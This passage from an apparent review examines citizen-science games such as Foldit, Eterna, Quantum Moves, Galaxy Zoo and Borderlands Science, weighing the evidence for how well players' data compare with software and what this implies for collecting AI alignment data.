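This result is still encouraging for anyone recruiting the public, because an explanation takes almost no effort to give. It also suggests that a project should avoid giving the impression that nobody uses the answers. For *Practical recommendations from a multi-perspective needs and challenges assessment of citizen science games* (2023), Miller, Vepřek and colleagues interviewed players and staff from ten citizen-science games. They found that players wanted communication with the scientists and recognition for their contributions, and that some were afraid of submitting bad data. Many players had answered an open invitation, so the sample probably over-represents the most committed.

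Another experiment on Mechanical Turk did find a gain in quality. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) noted in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* that higher pay generally made workers more willing to accept a task or quicker to finish it, without improving the work. They varied a task's pay and its intrinsic appeal, for example by framing it as help for others. Greater intrinsic appeal improved quality, and the two kinds of motivation reinforced each other, which is the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

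The two studies differed in their tasks, pay and stated purposes, and any of these differences could explain why this framing improved quality when Chandler and Kapelner's did not.

Workers who would label extra images for cancer research may also be less willing to do so to improve an AI company's chatbot. Santy and colleagues note that some users of the programming site Stack Overflow altered or deleted their own posts to hinder AI training on them. Neither of these experiments tested improving a chatbot as a motive, although that motive matters most for alignment data.

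### A plain game and a story game

Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang compared two games built around the same scientific task. Happy Match adds a score to the task, which Miller and colleagues describe as classifying moths, sharks and rays. Forgotten Island is a point-and-click adventure told partly through comic panels and conversations with a robot. To advance the story, players have to classify moth images in a small game within it.

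The accuracy of the classifications did not differ significantly between the two games, although the story in Forgotten Island gave players a reason to rush through classifying moths to reach the next scene, and some of them cheated. People who played only briefly still gave usable data.

This is the best evidence in this group that a game can be entertaining without spoiling the data. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the games were equally accurate. The games also differed in more than their story, so the comparison can't isolate the story's effect. And the task had correct answers that an expert could supply, unlike questions of value.

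Competition also divided volunteers in Old Weather, a long-running project in which people transcribe weather records from historical ships' logs to help climate research. Each volunteer joins a ship as a cadet and can rise to lieutenant, and whoever has transcribed the most pages becomes captain. Eveleigh and colleagues surveyed and interviewed volunteers about the scheme in 2013. Some enjoyed working towards a promotion or defending a captaincy. Others ignored the ranks or found them discouraging, and some worried that competing over page counts would reward speed over accuracy.

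These are people's accounts of their own motives, and Eveleigh and colleagues had no comparison group of volunteers without ranks. But the answers show how an experiment's average can hide differences between people. A leaderboard could increase total output by motivating a few competitive people, even if several others leave. That may be acceptable for a project that only needs pages transcribed, but it is worse for one that needs a range of opinions, because the project loses the opinions of those who leave.

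### Could games give both quality and quantity?

Santy and colleagues argue from the research on motivation that data-collection platforms face a trade-off between quality and quantity largely because of their design. Workers may begin with some interest in a task as well as a wish for pay. As the interest fades, platforms raise the pay and tighten their control, and workers respond by looking for the fastest way to finish. Breaking work into tiny repetitive pieces makes this worse, because people lose sight of the work's purpose.

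They contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people willingly write a lot of useful material without pay, and suggest that games could combine this willingness with the structure that AI developers need. A game's rules can steer players towards a particular kind of problem, while curiosity and competition keep them playing.

The first part of the argument, that payment erodes interest, is well supported for activities people already enjoy. There is much less evidence for it in the dull tasks that make up most paid labelling, and Rogstadius and colleagues found that pay and interest worked together. The proposed spiral of fading interest and rising pay would take months or years to develop, and none of the experiments above followed workers long enough to observe it.

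Chandler and Kapelner's experiment partly supports the argument about fragmentation. Workers did more of a small, repetitive task when they were told its purpose. The task stayed just as fragmented, so a developer may be able to get some of the benefit by explaining a task's purpose, without building a game.

Wikipedia is a weaker comparison than it seems, because its editors choose what to write about. An AI developer often needs answers to particular questions, including tedious ones that nobody would choose. Wikipedia's unpaid editors also differ from people who label images for money, and the editors' enthusiasm may explain the quality of their articles as much as the absence of pay does.

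The claim that games can improve quality and quantity together is the hardest to support. Mekler and colleagues got more tags but not better ones, and Prestopnik and colleagues found that a story did no detectable harm, which doesn't show an improvement. Santy and colleagues cite CommonsenseQA 2.0, the gamified question-answering dataset, as a case where both improved. Most of the other trials measured quality on tasks with known answers, so they don't show whether points would make anyone weigh two chatbot replies more carefully.

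Santy and colleagues acknowledge that players might deserve payment for valuable data and that promising payment could change why they play. They suggest recognising contributors afterwards. This resembles the surprise certificate in the drawing experiment, which did not harm motivation. It would be difficult to repeat, however, because once players learn that a game rewards contributors at the end of each season, they will expect the next reward.

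If games really keep people interested for years, it is unclear why Santy and colleagues know of no lasting example in machine learning. They cite Foldit and the citizen-science platform Zooniverse as successes in other fields. Alaghbari and colleagues describe Google Crowdsource, where volunteers label images and check translations for points and badges, as an established platform. It is close to a counterexample, but it is a set of gamified tasks rather than a game.

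In interviews about citizen-science games, Miller and colleagues heard about limited funding, rapid turnover among software developers and old code that became harder to maintain. Many of the developers were students or part-time staff, who often had to fill several roles at once. A university team can lose its grant and its only programmer while thousands of people still want to play, so player boredom may not be the main reason these games close.

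## Problem-solving games: Foldit, Eterna and Quantum Moves

Foldit's developers released the game in 2008, and scientists still set puzzles for it. Players solve problems rather than label pictures or choose between answers, and the computer scores each attempt immediately. Foldit and two similar games, Eterna and Quantum Moves, provide evidence on what happens when thousands of people try to maximise a proxy score, and on whether a machine can learn from records of their play.

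### Foldit's score and tools

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually the one with the lowest energy. Rosetta, a program for modelling proteins, estimates the energy of any proposed shape. The estimate combines physical effects, such as the repulsion between atoms too close together, with statistics about the shapes of known proteins. Foldit reverses the sign of this estimate so that a lower energy earns a higher score, and it ranks players on a leaderboard.

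Players can drag the chain, attach bands that pull two parts together, freeze a section or cut the chain. Commands called "wiggle" and "shake" then make many small automatic adjustments that raise the score. Players can save a series of commands as a script, called a recipe, and share it.

Rosetta on its own searches for good shapes partly at random. Foldit's designers kept the automatic adjustments but let people take over the random part. They hoped people would be better at judging when to accept a worse shape on the way to a better one.

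### Early successes

*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) compared players with Rosetta's automatic search on proteins whose true shapes were not yet public. Players beat the software on some, especially where a large part of the chain had to move. In examples from the Baker Lab, the group behind Rosetta, players rotated a whole misplaced helix and flipped a misaligned strand into position. Changes of that size often lower the score before they raise it, so a search that makes small improvements is likely to miss them.

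The best-known result came in 2011, when Foldit players guessed the shape of an enzyme from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus that is relevant to HIV research. X-ray experiments give only part of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, and the players' guess was good enough to supply the rest. *Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick and Haydon, 2019) reports that later that year players also helped redesign a different enzyme, making it 18 times as active.

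Foldit's developers also studied the recipes players shared. One of the most popular, Blue Fuse, repeatedly weakened and restored the penalty for overlapping atoms, adjusting the protein's shape in between. Rosetta's scientists had independently developed a very similar method, Fast Relax, but had not yet published it. Recipes are particularly useful evidence of skill because other people can read them, run them and compare them with existing software. They can't do this with a player's intuition.

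*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) describes a later contest in which 469 Foldit players competed against two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs. Each had to fit a protein chain into an electron-density map, which shows roughly where the atoms lie. A team of Foldit players produced the best model, which fitted the experimental data slightly better than the crystallographers' best and had the fewest clashes between atoms.

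This comparison was slightly uneven. Foldit made players model every part of the chain, including parts where the map was too blurred to be useful. To correct for this, the researchers removed the parts that the best crystallographer had left out, so the winning model relied partly on an expert's judgment. The players also had Rosetta's detailed energy estimate, whereas the crystallographers used a program that checked only local geometry. Horowitz and colleagues think this difference probably explains some of the players' success.

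### High scores for bad proteins

When the developers first added electron-density maps to Foldit, players ignored them. The maps were only a visual guide, and players could earn more points with their usual strategies. After the developers changed the score to include how well a model fit the map, players built accurate models.

Errors in the score caused more trouble when players began to design new proteins. A designer chooses the amino acids as well as the shape, which gives far more ways to reach a high score. By 2014 players were successfully designing bundles of helices, which tend to be very stable and get better scores from Rosetta than other shapes. Koepnick and Haydon say that players soon grew bored with bundles but had to keep making them to stay competitive.

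The developers then asked for harder designs that combined helices with flat sheets. Even the highest-scoring designs failed to fold properly in the laboratory. The team announced its first batch for testing in February 2015 and had no further results to announce for two years. It tried a tool that compared each design with a large database of proteins, but eventually abandoned the tool because it made the game extremely slow.

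Players helped find the cause when they noticed a discrepancy in some design tools. Rosetta was inaccurate for certain protein backbone shapes that are rare in nature but players used regularly. The developers corrected the energy function and added tools that guided players towards more realistic designs.

Players' results then improved greatly. Pan and Kortemme (2021), in *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, report that players produced more than ten million models for the 2019 design study. The developers tested 146 of the best, and 56 (38%) folded well. The developers also determined the detailed structures of four, and all four closely matched the players' models. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* gives a success rate of 43% (269 of 614 designs) across 11 protein-design studies, and rates of 88% and 21% for two different types of protein. The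 players' rate is respectable by comparison, although the types of protein differed and the developers had chosen the 146 from so many candidates.

The failed designs are a case of reward hacking by people, though the players were not cheating, since the goal of the game was a higher score. Their failures were also useful, and the Foldit team says it relied on players at every step to expose problems with the score. A doctoral thesis from the project, also called *Protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), adds that the work revealed unstated assumptions made by expert protein engineers. Experts who know what a realistic protein looks like may never try the odd shapes that reveal an error.

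A developer could test a reward model in a similar way, by asking players for answers that score well but that people dislike. However, many chatbot answers have no equivalent of the laboratory tests that the Foldit team used to identify bad proteins. Even with those tests, the team took about two years to find out why the proteins were bad.

### Repairing models and designing drugs

In recent Foldit puzzles, players have tried to repair faulty protein models. For *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) took 58 poor-quality models from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. They ran the automatic repair program PDB-REDO on each original model and on the winning player's version. Starting from the player's version gave better overall quality in 43 cases and worse in 13.

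The measure of overall quality mostly reflects whether the geometry is plausible, for example whether atoms clash, and Foldit's own score rewards much the same thing. Fit to the experimental data is a more independent test, and it showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four. This is a little disappointing because the researchers had chosen each winner for its fit to the data, from about 100 high-scoring candidates.

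One player, Galaxie, had the best score in ten of the 58 puzzles. Most winners combined adjustments by hand with automatic tools, but some used only scripts and automatic tools. Petrides and colleagues take these fully automated wins as a sign that software for the task could improve considerably. They compared the players' work only with PDB-REDO, not with the best scripts run on all 58 models, so it is unclear how much the players' own judgment added.

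Foldit players also design possible drugs in a mode called Drugit. In *Drugit*, Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) ran ten puzzles in which players designed small molecules to bind to VHL, a protein that some experimental drugs use to destroy other proteins. Of the 333 players who opened the puzzles, 160 contributed at least one new compound. The first round had no penalty for greasy, water-repelling molecules, and players' designs were far too greasy. Adding a penalty brought the next puzzle's designs into a better range. The chemists could calculate greasiness directly, so this flaw in the score was much easier to find than the one in Rosetta.

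Software filters and experts reduced about 6,500 compounds to 19, and chemists altered some of the designs along the way. Laboratory tests confirmed that one of the resulting compounds binds to VHL, though weakly. A crystal structure showed it bound to the protein much as the player had intended. This shows that players can contribute a usable idea, but the experts did much of the work, and the study had no comparison group of chemists or design software.

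AI has taken over much of Foldit's original task, because programs such as AlphaFold can predict many proteins' shapes from their amino acids. A newcomer to the game's forum, hikerguy62, asked in *Is FoltId still useful to scientists?* whether people could still make a difference. A staff member replied that they could, and that the active science puzzles mainly involved repairing experimental models and designing small molecules. The repairs may even help the AI, because further progress in structure prediction depends on an accurate Protein Data Bank, as Petrides and colleagues point out.

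### What a network learned from Eterna players

Eterna, which opened in 2011, is a game about RNA, a chain built from four bases (A, U, G and C). Certain bases pair up and make the chain fold. The player sees a target shape and changes bases until the game's software predicts that the chain will fold into it. Advanced players can also submit designs for laboratory testing, so they learn where the software's predictions are wrong.

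Some of these designs have been valuable. *Minimization of the E. coli ribosome, aided and optimized by community science* (Tangpradabkul, Palo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build a small working model of the core of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. An Eterna player changed 12 of the model's 284 bases, which improved its folding and its ability to bind other molecules.

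Eterna also records players' moves, which are demonstrations of how to solve a puzzle. *EternaBrain* (Koodli, Keep and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn from these moves. The team began with 1.8 million moves from 12 of the most-played puzzles. For each move, the network received the current bases, the predicted and target shapes, and their energies. One version learned to predict where the player would make the next change, and another which base the player would choose there.

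The network learned almost nothing that applied to new moves. It predicted the base correctly 34% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and the location 2.1% of the time, compared with 1.9%. It could not solve even the easiest puzzle in Eterna100, a standard set of 100 puzzles. Koodli and colleagues suggest that players of these early puzzles used very different strategies or clicked without a clear strategy.

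They then switched to about 30,000 moves by 72 players who had each solved at least 3,000 puzzles. Accuracy rose to 51% for the base and 34% for the location. The players' expertise may explain much of this improvement, but the researchers also changed the puzzles and gave the network a clearer description of which bases should pair, so the experiment can't show how much.

Even the improved network depended heavily on having seen the same puzzles. When Koodli and colleagues trained it on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, its accuracy fell to or below random guessing. Its accuracy was higher when they held back half of the players instead, at 38% for the base and 11% for the location. The experts evidently shared some habits, but the network could not apply them to unfamiliar puzzles.

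Koodli and colleagues next added six strategies by hand. Players had worked these out and taught them to newcomers in tutorial puzzles. One strategy, for instance, is to put a strong G–C pair at each end of a paired section. The numbers of Eterna100 puzzles solved were:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Network trained on expert moves | 20 |
| Six hand-coded strategies | 50 |
| Network and strategies together | 61 |
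| Best of six earlier programs | 54 |
| NEMO, a search program without a neural network | 98 |
| Each of the top ten human players | 100 |

With the recorded moves, the program solved 11 more puzzles than the hand-coded strategies could alone. This gain matters because the later puzzles are much harder, but players' knowledge was clearly more useful to the program as explicit rules than as examples to imitate. Two programs that learned by trial and error, without records of human play, solved 60 and 65 puzzles, about as many as EternaBrain.

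The recordings also left out some of what made the experts good. Koodli and colleagues note that players often build smaller practice puzzles or reason mathematically about a solution, and the move records contain neither. A larger modern network might learn more from the same moves, but it would still have to infer the reasoning behind them. A project that collects demonstrations from players could also ask them to explain their strategies.

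### Quantum Moves and the broken algorithm

Foldit and Eterna encouraged physicists at Aarhus University in Denmark to try making a game about quantum mechanics. Their project, ScienceAtHome, released Quantum Moves, in which players move a simulated atom with optical tweezers, a device that holds atoms in laser light. In its main puzzle, Bring Home Water, the atom appears as liquid in a dip. The player uses a mouse to fetch the liquid and carry it to a target area without leaving it sloshing.

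Fidelity, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the atom's final state matches the target. High fidelity is harder to achieve in less time, and the aim is to reach, say, 0.999 as quickly as possible. An early description of the game, *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015), left open whether players succeeded through luck, skill at the game or some understanding of the physics.

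In 2016 the Quantum Moves developers reported in *Nature* that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. They had refined players' solutions with automatic optimisation and compared the results with those of KASS, an algorithm that started from random points. KASS did much worse despite running for hundreds of millions of steps. The developers also built a new method from the players' strategies and reported that it beat the leading algorithms.

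#### A simpler optimiser

The physicist Dries Sels doubted this and tried a very basic optimiser in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017). In one test, it divided the available time into 40 steps and allowed 128 tweezer positions at each step. It started with a random path and went through the steps in random order, trying all 128 positions at each one and keeping the best, with the rest of the path unchanged. It repeated this until no single change helped.

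One pass through the path takes 40 × 128 = 5,120 evaluations, or a few seconds on a laptop. Many runs finished after about four passes. Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, repeated the test and found that the optimiser beat every player by a wide margin. Two other standard algorithms did too, one of them a version of the method KASS was based on.

Sels also explained why people were fairly good at the game. An atom in an accelerating trap feels a backward push, like a passenger in an accelerating car, and escapes if the push is too strong. Suppose the trap has depth *A* and width *σ*, and the atom has mass *m*. The trap can then hold the atom up to an acceleration of *A*/(*mσ*√e). A simple smooth path of length *L* that takes time *T* has a peak acceleration of 6*L*/*T*². Setting the two equal gives the shortest time in which the trap can carry the atom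 along that path:

T = √(6mLσ√e / A)

With the game's values, this gives 0.092 to 0.102 in the game's units of time, which agrees with the numerical results. The formula contains nothing specific to quantum mechanics. Players could do well by relying on their everyday experience of carrying liquid without spilling it.

#### The sign error and the retraction

Nobody had yet explained why KASS performed so badly. The developers initially disputed Grønlund's results and attributed them to more advanced software. They provided the code almost half a year after Grønlund asked for it. Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, traced the problem to a single wrong sign in the formula for adjusting the tweezer's strength. The error made KASS search for the worst strength instead of the best, so it gradually switched off the tweezer meant to carry the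 atom.

After Grønlund corrected that one sign, KASS beat all the players' solutions. Starting KASS from a player's solution gave similar results to starting it at random. Grønlund also found that the developers had optimised the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one they had named. Although the paper credited players with discovering two strategies, they had all followed the same one.

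*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the developers' request. An editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* quotes them as saying that the code error invalidated the quantitative results. In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the developers acknowledge that they had compared players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". They describe the corrected algorithm as roughly equal to the combination of players and software, a milder verdict than Grønlund's. On either account, the paper was no longer evidence that players could do something that software could not.

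#### What a fair comparison needs

The error was easy to miss because the computer's poor results made the players look good. The comparison also seemed thorough because it used so much computing time, with 2,400 reported runs of six hours each, or 600 days in total. But plotting the tweezer's strength would have shown it fading to nothing, and running a simple standard algorithm would have shown that the problem was easy.

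A fair comparison should therefore include the simplest methods that might work, and researchers should first test each program on problems with known answers. They should also apply the same automatic refinement to human and machine solutions. Publishing the code lets critics look for mistakes that the researchers have no incentive to find. Researchers should run similar checks when they claim that players can find chatbot faults that automated attacks miss, because a badly configured attack program would make the players look better than they are.

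The developers applied many of these lessons to Quantum Moves 2, a new game with new code. *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control* (Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare players with several algorithms on three problems. Players could run a standard optimiser inside the game. On two problems, the shortest time in which players reached a fidelity of 0.99 was within 2% of the best result from a computer cluster. On the third, it was about 7% worse because many players stopped the optimiser too early.

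Jensen and colleagues also used players' paths as starting points for optimisation on the cluster. This was the only method that came close to the best results on all three problems. In Bring Home Water, the fastest strategy is to pull the atom the wrong way at first, so that the original trap helps to push it back towards the target. In one test, a gradient-based optimiser found this strategy from about 13% of players' paths, but from at most about 3.5% of random paths, even after the researchers made the random paths less jittery.

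But Sels's optimiser found the same strategy easily from random paths. On the second problem, the gradient-based optimiser reached the best solutions from random paths as well as from players' paths. A researcher who ran both algorithms and kept the better result would therefore have matched the players on two of the three problems. On the third, players' paths gave better results for some durations and random paths for others. Players' paths could still be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which algorithm suits a problem, a much smaller advantage than the developers claimed in 2016.

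## Volunteer classification: Galaxy Zoo, Zooniverse and Borderlands Science

A program can score every attempt in Foldit, Eterna and Quantum Moves. In 2007 no program could reliably check whether a volunteer had correctly identified a spiral galaxy in a telescope image. Classification projects therefore show each item to many people and count their answers, which provides a label and an estimate of its reliability.

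### From votes to labels

Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007 with images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Volunteers classified one galaxy at a time by pressing one of six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen edge-on), merger, and "star or don't know". *Galaxy Zoo* (Land, Slosar and colleagues, 2008) reports that by late November, 85,276 people had cast over 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies. The analysis kept only one vote per person for each galaxy, which left an average of 39 votes per galaxy.

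The vote fraction is the share of a galaxy's votes that went to a particular answer. If 33 of 39 people chose "elliptical", that answer's vote fraction is 85%. Land and colleagues called a galaxy's label "clean" if it had at least ten votes and one answer took more than 80% of them, and "superclean" if one answer took more than 95%. About a third of the galaxies, 291,626, met the 80% standard.

To put a confidence on these thresholds, they asked how likely such agreement would be if everyone pressed buttons at random. Each button would then get one-sixth of the votes on average, and with *n* votes the standard deviation of the fraction would be:

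√((1/6 × 5/6) / n)

With ten votes the standard deviation is 0.118, so a fraction of 80% is more than five standard deviations above one-sixth. With 39 votes it is more than ten standard deviations above. These figures rule out random clicking, but not a mistake that most people make.

Land and colleagues also tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority. The results hardly changed, so they counted all votes equally. They pointed out that such weighting assumes the majority is right and may penalise people who look more carefully than average. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), a catalogue of over 41,000 galaxies, also leaves the votes unweighted, partly because weighting would have affected few volunteers.

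Volunteers' labels matched experts' labels well. Land and colleagues describe the agreement with two sets of expert classifications as exceptionally good, and *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) describes the basic classifications as consistent with those of professional astronomers. However, the clean sample excludes galaxies the volunteers disagreed about, and experts might well have disagreed about those too.

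### Too many anticlockwise spirals

If the universe has no preferred direction, about half of all spiral galaxies should appear to wind each way. The clean sample contained 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, more than seven standard deviations from an even split. The excess was similar at all distances, so Land and colleagues suspected a bias in the volunteers' classifications rather than a real asymmetry among the galaxies.

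They tested this by putting mirror images of 91,303 galaxies on the site, along with unmirrored black-and-white copies. They collected votes on both at the same time because volunteers' behaviour varied from month to month, especially after a newsletter brought a surge of visitors. Mirroring turns an anticlockwise spiral into a clockwise one, so a real excess of anticlockwise spirals should have become a clockwise excess in the mirrored images. Instead, anticlockwise received more votes in both sets, with an average of 6.0% against 5.5% for clockwise on the unmirrored images and 5.9% against 5.6% on the mirrored ones. When the researchers took a random sample and kept only the galaxies with a clean direction both before and after mirroring, they had 739 of each.

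The test showed that the volunteers had a bias but not what caused it. People may find anticlockwise patterns easier to see, or the site's buttons and tutorial images may have influenced them. A few saboteurs could not have caused it, because volunteers in general pressed the anticlockwise button more often.

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that volunteers disagreed about whether a galaxy had visible arms, but almost never about which way the arms wound. When the arms were faint, volunteers were slightly more likely to report them if they wound anticlockwise, so the extra anticlockwise votes were ones that would otherwise have gone to the "elliptical" and edge-on categories.

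Hayes and colleagues checked this with SpArcFiRe, a program that traces spiral arms. When they mirrored 29,250 test images, it reversed its answer for all but five. A smaller excess remained when SpArcFiRe judged direction but volunteers' votes decided which galaxies counted as spirals. The excess disappeared once a second program, which had no information about direction, chose the spirals, even when volunteers judged the direction.

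*Large-scale asymmetry in the distribution of galaxy spin directions* (2023) disputes this. It compares the use of a single button before and after the images were mirrored, which cancels out any general preference for that button. Volunteers labelled 5,044 superclean galaxies as clockwise in the original images and 5,155 in the mirrored ones, which is consistent with a small real anticlockwise excess. But a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Land and colleagues' data could not exclude a real excess of up to about 2%, so the dispute is about a much smaller effect than the original one.

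The bias persisted even among galaxies whose direction every volunteer agreed on. More votes would not have removed it, and giving extra weight to people who agreed with the majority could have reinforced it. The mirror test revealed the bias because the researchers knew how flipping the images should change the right answers, even though they didn't know the answers themselves. Developers can test preference judgments the same way. If people favour whichever chatbot answer appears first, swapping the order will expose this without anyone deciding which answer is better.

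### Classifiers trained on votes

The next version of the project asked volunteers more detailed questions. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies. Each classification could include several answers, and *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a paper on neural networks, puts the total at about 60 million answers over 14 months. Astronomers wanted software that could classify galaxies faster, and the volunteers' answers gave them a large training set.

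The catalogue included three kinds of vote fraction to train on. The first was the raw fraction, and the second gave less weight to inconsistent volunteers. The third, called "debiased", estimated how people would have voted if the galaxy had been closer, because faraway galaxies look small and blurred and volunteers miss some of their features.

The neural-network paper used the raw votes because the debiased fractions, though they should be closest to the truth about a galaxy, don't describe what its image shows. A network trained on debiased fractions would have to predict spiral arms that were invisible in the image, so the developers preferred to predict the votes first and correct for distance afterwards. *Improving galaxy morphologies for SDSS with Deep Learning* (2017) also avoided the debiased fractions and trained on the weighted ones.

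A network trained this way learns to predict volunteers' answers, including any mistakes they share. Hayes and colleagues knew that such programs tend to reproduce the proportions in their training data, so they trained theirs on equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise galaxies, which they could do only because someone had already found the bias.

The neural-network paper also used active learning, in which a model selects the items whose labels would improve it most. The *AI Ethics Framework* of Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo and many other volunteer projects, describes other ways to divide the work between volunteers and software. In some projects, software removes blank images or makes a rough first sort. In others, volunteers correct the software's answers or examine unusual items it could not classify. Zooniverse reports that people and machines together usually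 produce better data than either alone.

This division can make a project harder to join, because newcomers have nothing simple to practise on if software takes all the easy images. Zooniverse warns project teams that fewer people may be able to take part. The vote fractions may also fall, because the remaining images are the ones volunteers are most likely to disagree about.

### A DNA puzzle inside a shooting game

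Galaxy Zoo attracted people who already liked astronomy, whereas Borderlands Science, which opened on 7 April 2020, was offered to people who had bought a shooting game. In *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*, Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues (2024) explain how they turned a genetics problem into a puzzle that these players would play.

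The problem is sequence alignment. Related bacteria carry similar versions of the same gene, but some versions have gained or lost a few letters. To compare them, a biologist writes the sequences in rows and inserts gaps so that matching letters fall in the same column. Good alignments help researchers identify which bacteria are closely related. This is easy for a few short sequences, but the team had 953,000 fragments, each 150 letters long, from stool samples that members of the public had sent to the American Gut Project.

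The researchers grouped similar fragments, chose 9,667 representatives and aligned them with the program PASTA. They cut small pieces from this alignment, removed the gaps and turned each piece into a puzzle. A player sees between 7 and 20 columns of coloured bricks that represent the four letters of the genetic code. Guides at the side show the most common letter at each position in the original alignment. The player inserts yellow gap bricks to push the other bricks into line with the guides, and earns a bonus for completing a row.

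A simple "greedy" program, which always takes the move with the largest immediate gain, plays each puzzle first. Its result sets both the number of gap bricks available and the score a player must beat to go on to the next puzzle. Beyond that score, players gain little by chasing the highest possible one.

The puzzle is on an arcade machine in a scientist's in-game laboratory, and characters from the Borderlands series introduce it. Delve reports that players who finished enough puzzles earned rewards such as outfits for their characters, and that some played hundreds more after earning every reward.

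By May 2023, 4.45 million players had visited the Borderlands Science machine, and about 90% of them had completed the tutorial and at least one real puzzle. Only around 10% did so in Phylo, an earlier sequence-alignment game by some of the same researchers. Borderlands players solved more than 135 million puzzles in total, with an average of 35 each and a median of 12. Phylo players completed an average of 5.7 and a median of two.

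However, each solution contributed less than in Phylo, where a few hundred solved puzzles could improve a small alignment. Borderlands Science needed millions. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues accept this as a consequence of simplifying the task until it was fun. But the game also depended less on experts. Removing everything contributed by the most active 10% of players lowered the results by only 14% compared with removing the same amount of data at random.

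### How the solutions became an alignment

The 2024 analysis covers about 75 million solutions to the first 1.4 million puzzles. The team aimed for around 45 people to attempt each puzzle, then measured how far each solution fell short of the best score and how far it was from the typical solution. They combined these two measures and used the result to discard about two-thirds of the solutions. They set the cut-off by checking rejected solutions and adjusting it until only clear outliers seemed to be left out.

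Each remaining solution counted as a vote on where the gaps should go. An algorithm then realigned every sequence to fit the votes as closely as possible, using information from PASTA or a reference database to fill any positions without votes. This resembles Galaxy Zoo's vote counting, but with much heavier filtering. A player's unusual improvement could be discarded because it differed too much from other players' solutions.

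Nobody knows the true alignment, so the researchers tested this one indirectly. They used it to build a family tree of the bacteria and measured how far that tree was from an established reference tree. The Kendall–Colijn distance compares where the common ancestors of pairs of bacteria sit in the two trees. The triplet distance counts groups of three that branch differently. Lower is better for both:

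| Source of the alignment | Kendall–Colijn distance | Triplet distance (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,115 | 52.2 |
| Greedy program | 1,246 | 80.2 |
| MAFFT | 1,298 | 80.9 |
| PASTA with extra processing | 1,521 | 73.4 |
| MUSCLE | 1,772 | 101.4 |
| PASTA | 2,193 | 86.6 |

MAFFT and MUSCLE are standard alignment programs. The comparison with the greedy program is especially useful because the Quantum Moves researchers mistakenly left out simple methods that would have beaten their players. The greedy program did better than most of the sophisticated methods on the first measure, and players beat it on both. But Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues had tuned their method for combining solutions on these same tree measures, which probably inflates the players' result.

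For this reason, they kept a separate test that measured how strongly differences in gut bacteria matched 74 facts about the people who gave samples, such as whether they had diabetes. The players' tree did not clearly beat the reference tree, which came from a method that places new sequences into an existing tree. The players' tree reached higher statistical significance on 13 of the facts and lower significance on 10.

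The players' changes to PASTA's alignment also tended to agree with the molecule's known shape, even though players saw only short fragments and had no information about how the whole molecule folds. This is good evidence that they had found real patterns and had not merely learned to score well.

### The gut-bacteria study

Borderlands Science was in the news again in December 2026 because of a study of inflammatory bowel disease. The paper, *AI-augmented citizen science alignments enable phylogeny-aware, clade-resolved analysis*, appeared in *iMeta* on 30 November. Martin reports in *Bacteria Linked to Inflammatory Bowel Disease Identified*, an article from the University of California San Diego, that the researchers linked the disease to levels of two groups of gut bacteria, *Alistipes* and *Pseudoruminococcus*. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether *Alistipes* protected against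 inflammation or promoted it.

Researchers, not players, found these links with the help of an AI system trained on players' solutions. Tech Times UK's *Borderlands 3 Players Helped Train AI to Find Gut Bacteria* (2026) reports that they trained the system on about 25,000 puzzles and one million solutions, which they selected for quality from the nearly 200 million that players had produced. They then used it with a separate method of analysis on a much larger collection of bacterial sequences.

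Martin's article attributes the study's data to about 20,000 players, while Tech Times UK describes microbiome data from about 20,000 people. The second version makes more sense, because Martin also says the number made the study larger than most previous microbiome research, and the size of such a study depends on how many people gave samples.

The result is a statistical association, so it does not show that either group of bacteria causes the disease, but it suggests that a machine can learn a usable skill from players. EternaBrain mostly failed to learn one from the recorded moves of Eterna players, though the tasks were quite different. Borderlands puzzles are small and similar, and the researchers trained on filtered solutions from dozens of people per puzzle. Measuring how much the players added would require comparing the system with a version trained on alignments made by software,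 and neither article mentions such a comparison.

### What volunteers agree to

Before their first puzzle, Borderlands players watched a video that explained where the data came from and how researchers would use their solutions. Taking part was optional, and the researchers collected only records of play. They later published all the solutions, including the order of each player's moves, under anonymous codes. They explain that they could not use a video game to obtain informed consent to share personal information.

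This seems reasonable for anonymous brick-sorting, which reveals almost nothing about a person. It would be harder to defend for a game about moral choices or private conversations with a chatbot, where the answers may be sensitive. Publication also lets other people train AI on the records for purposes not mentioned in the video.

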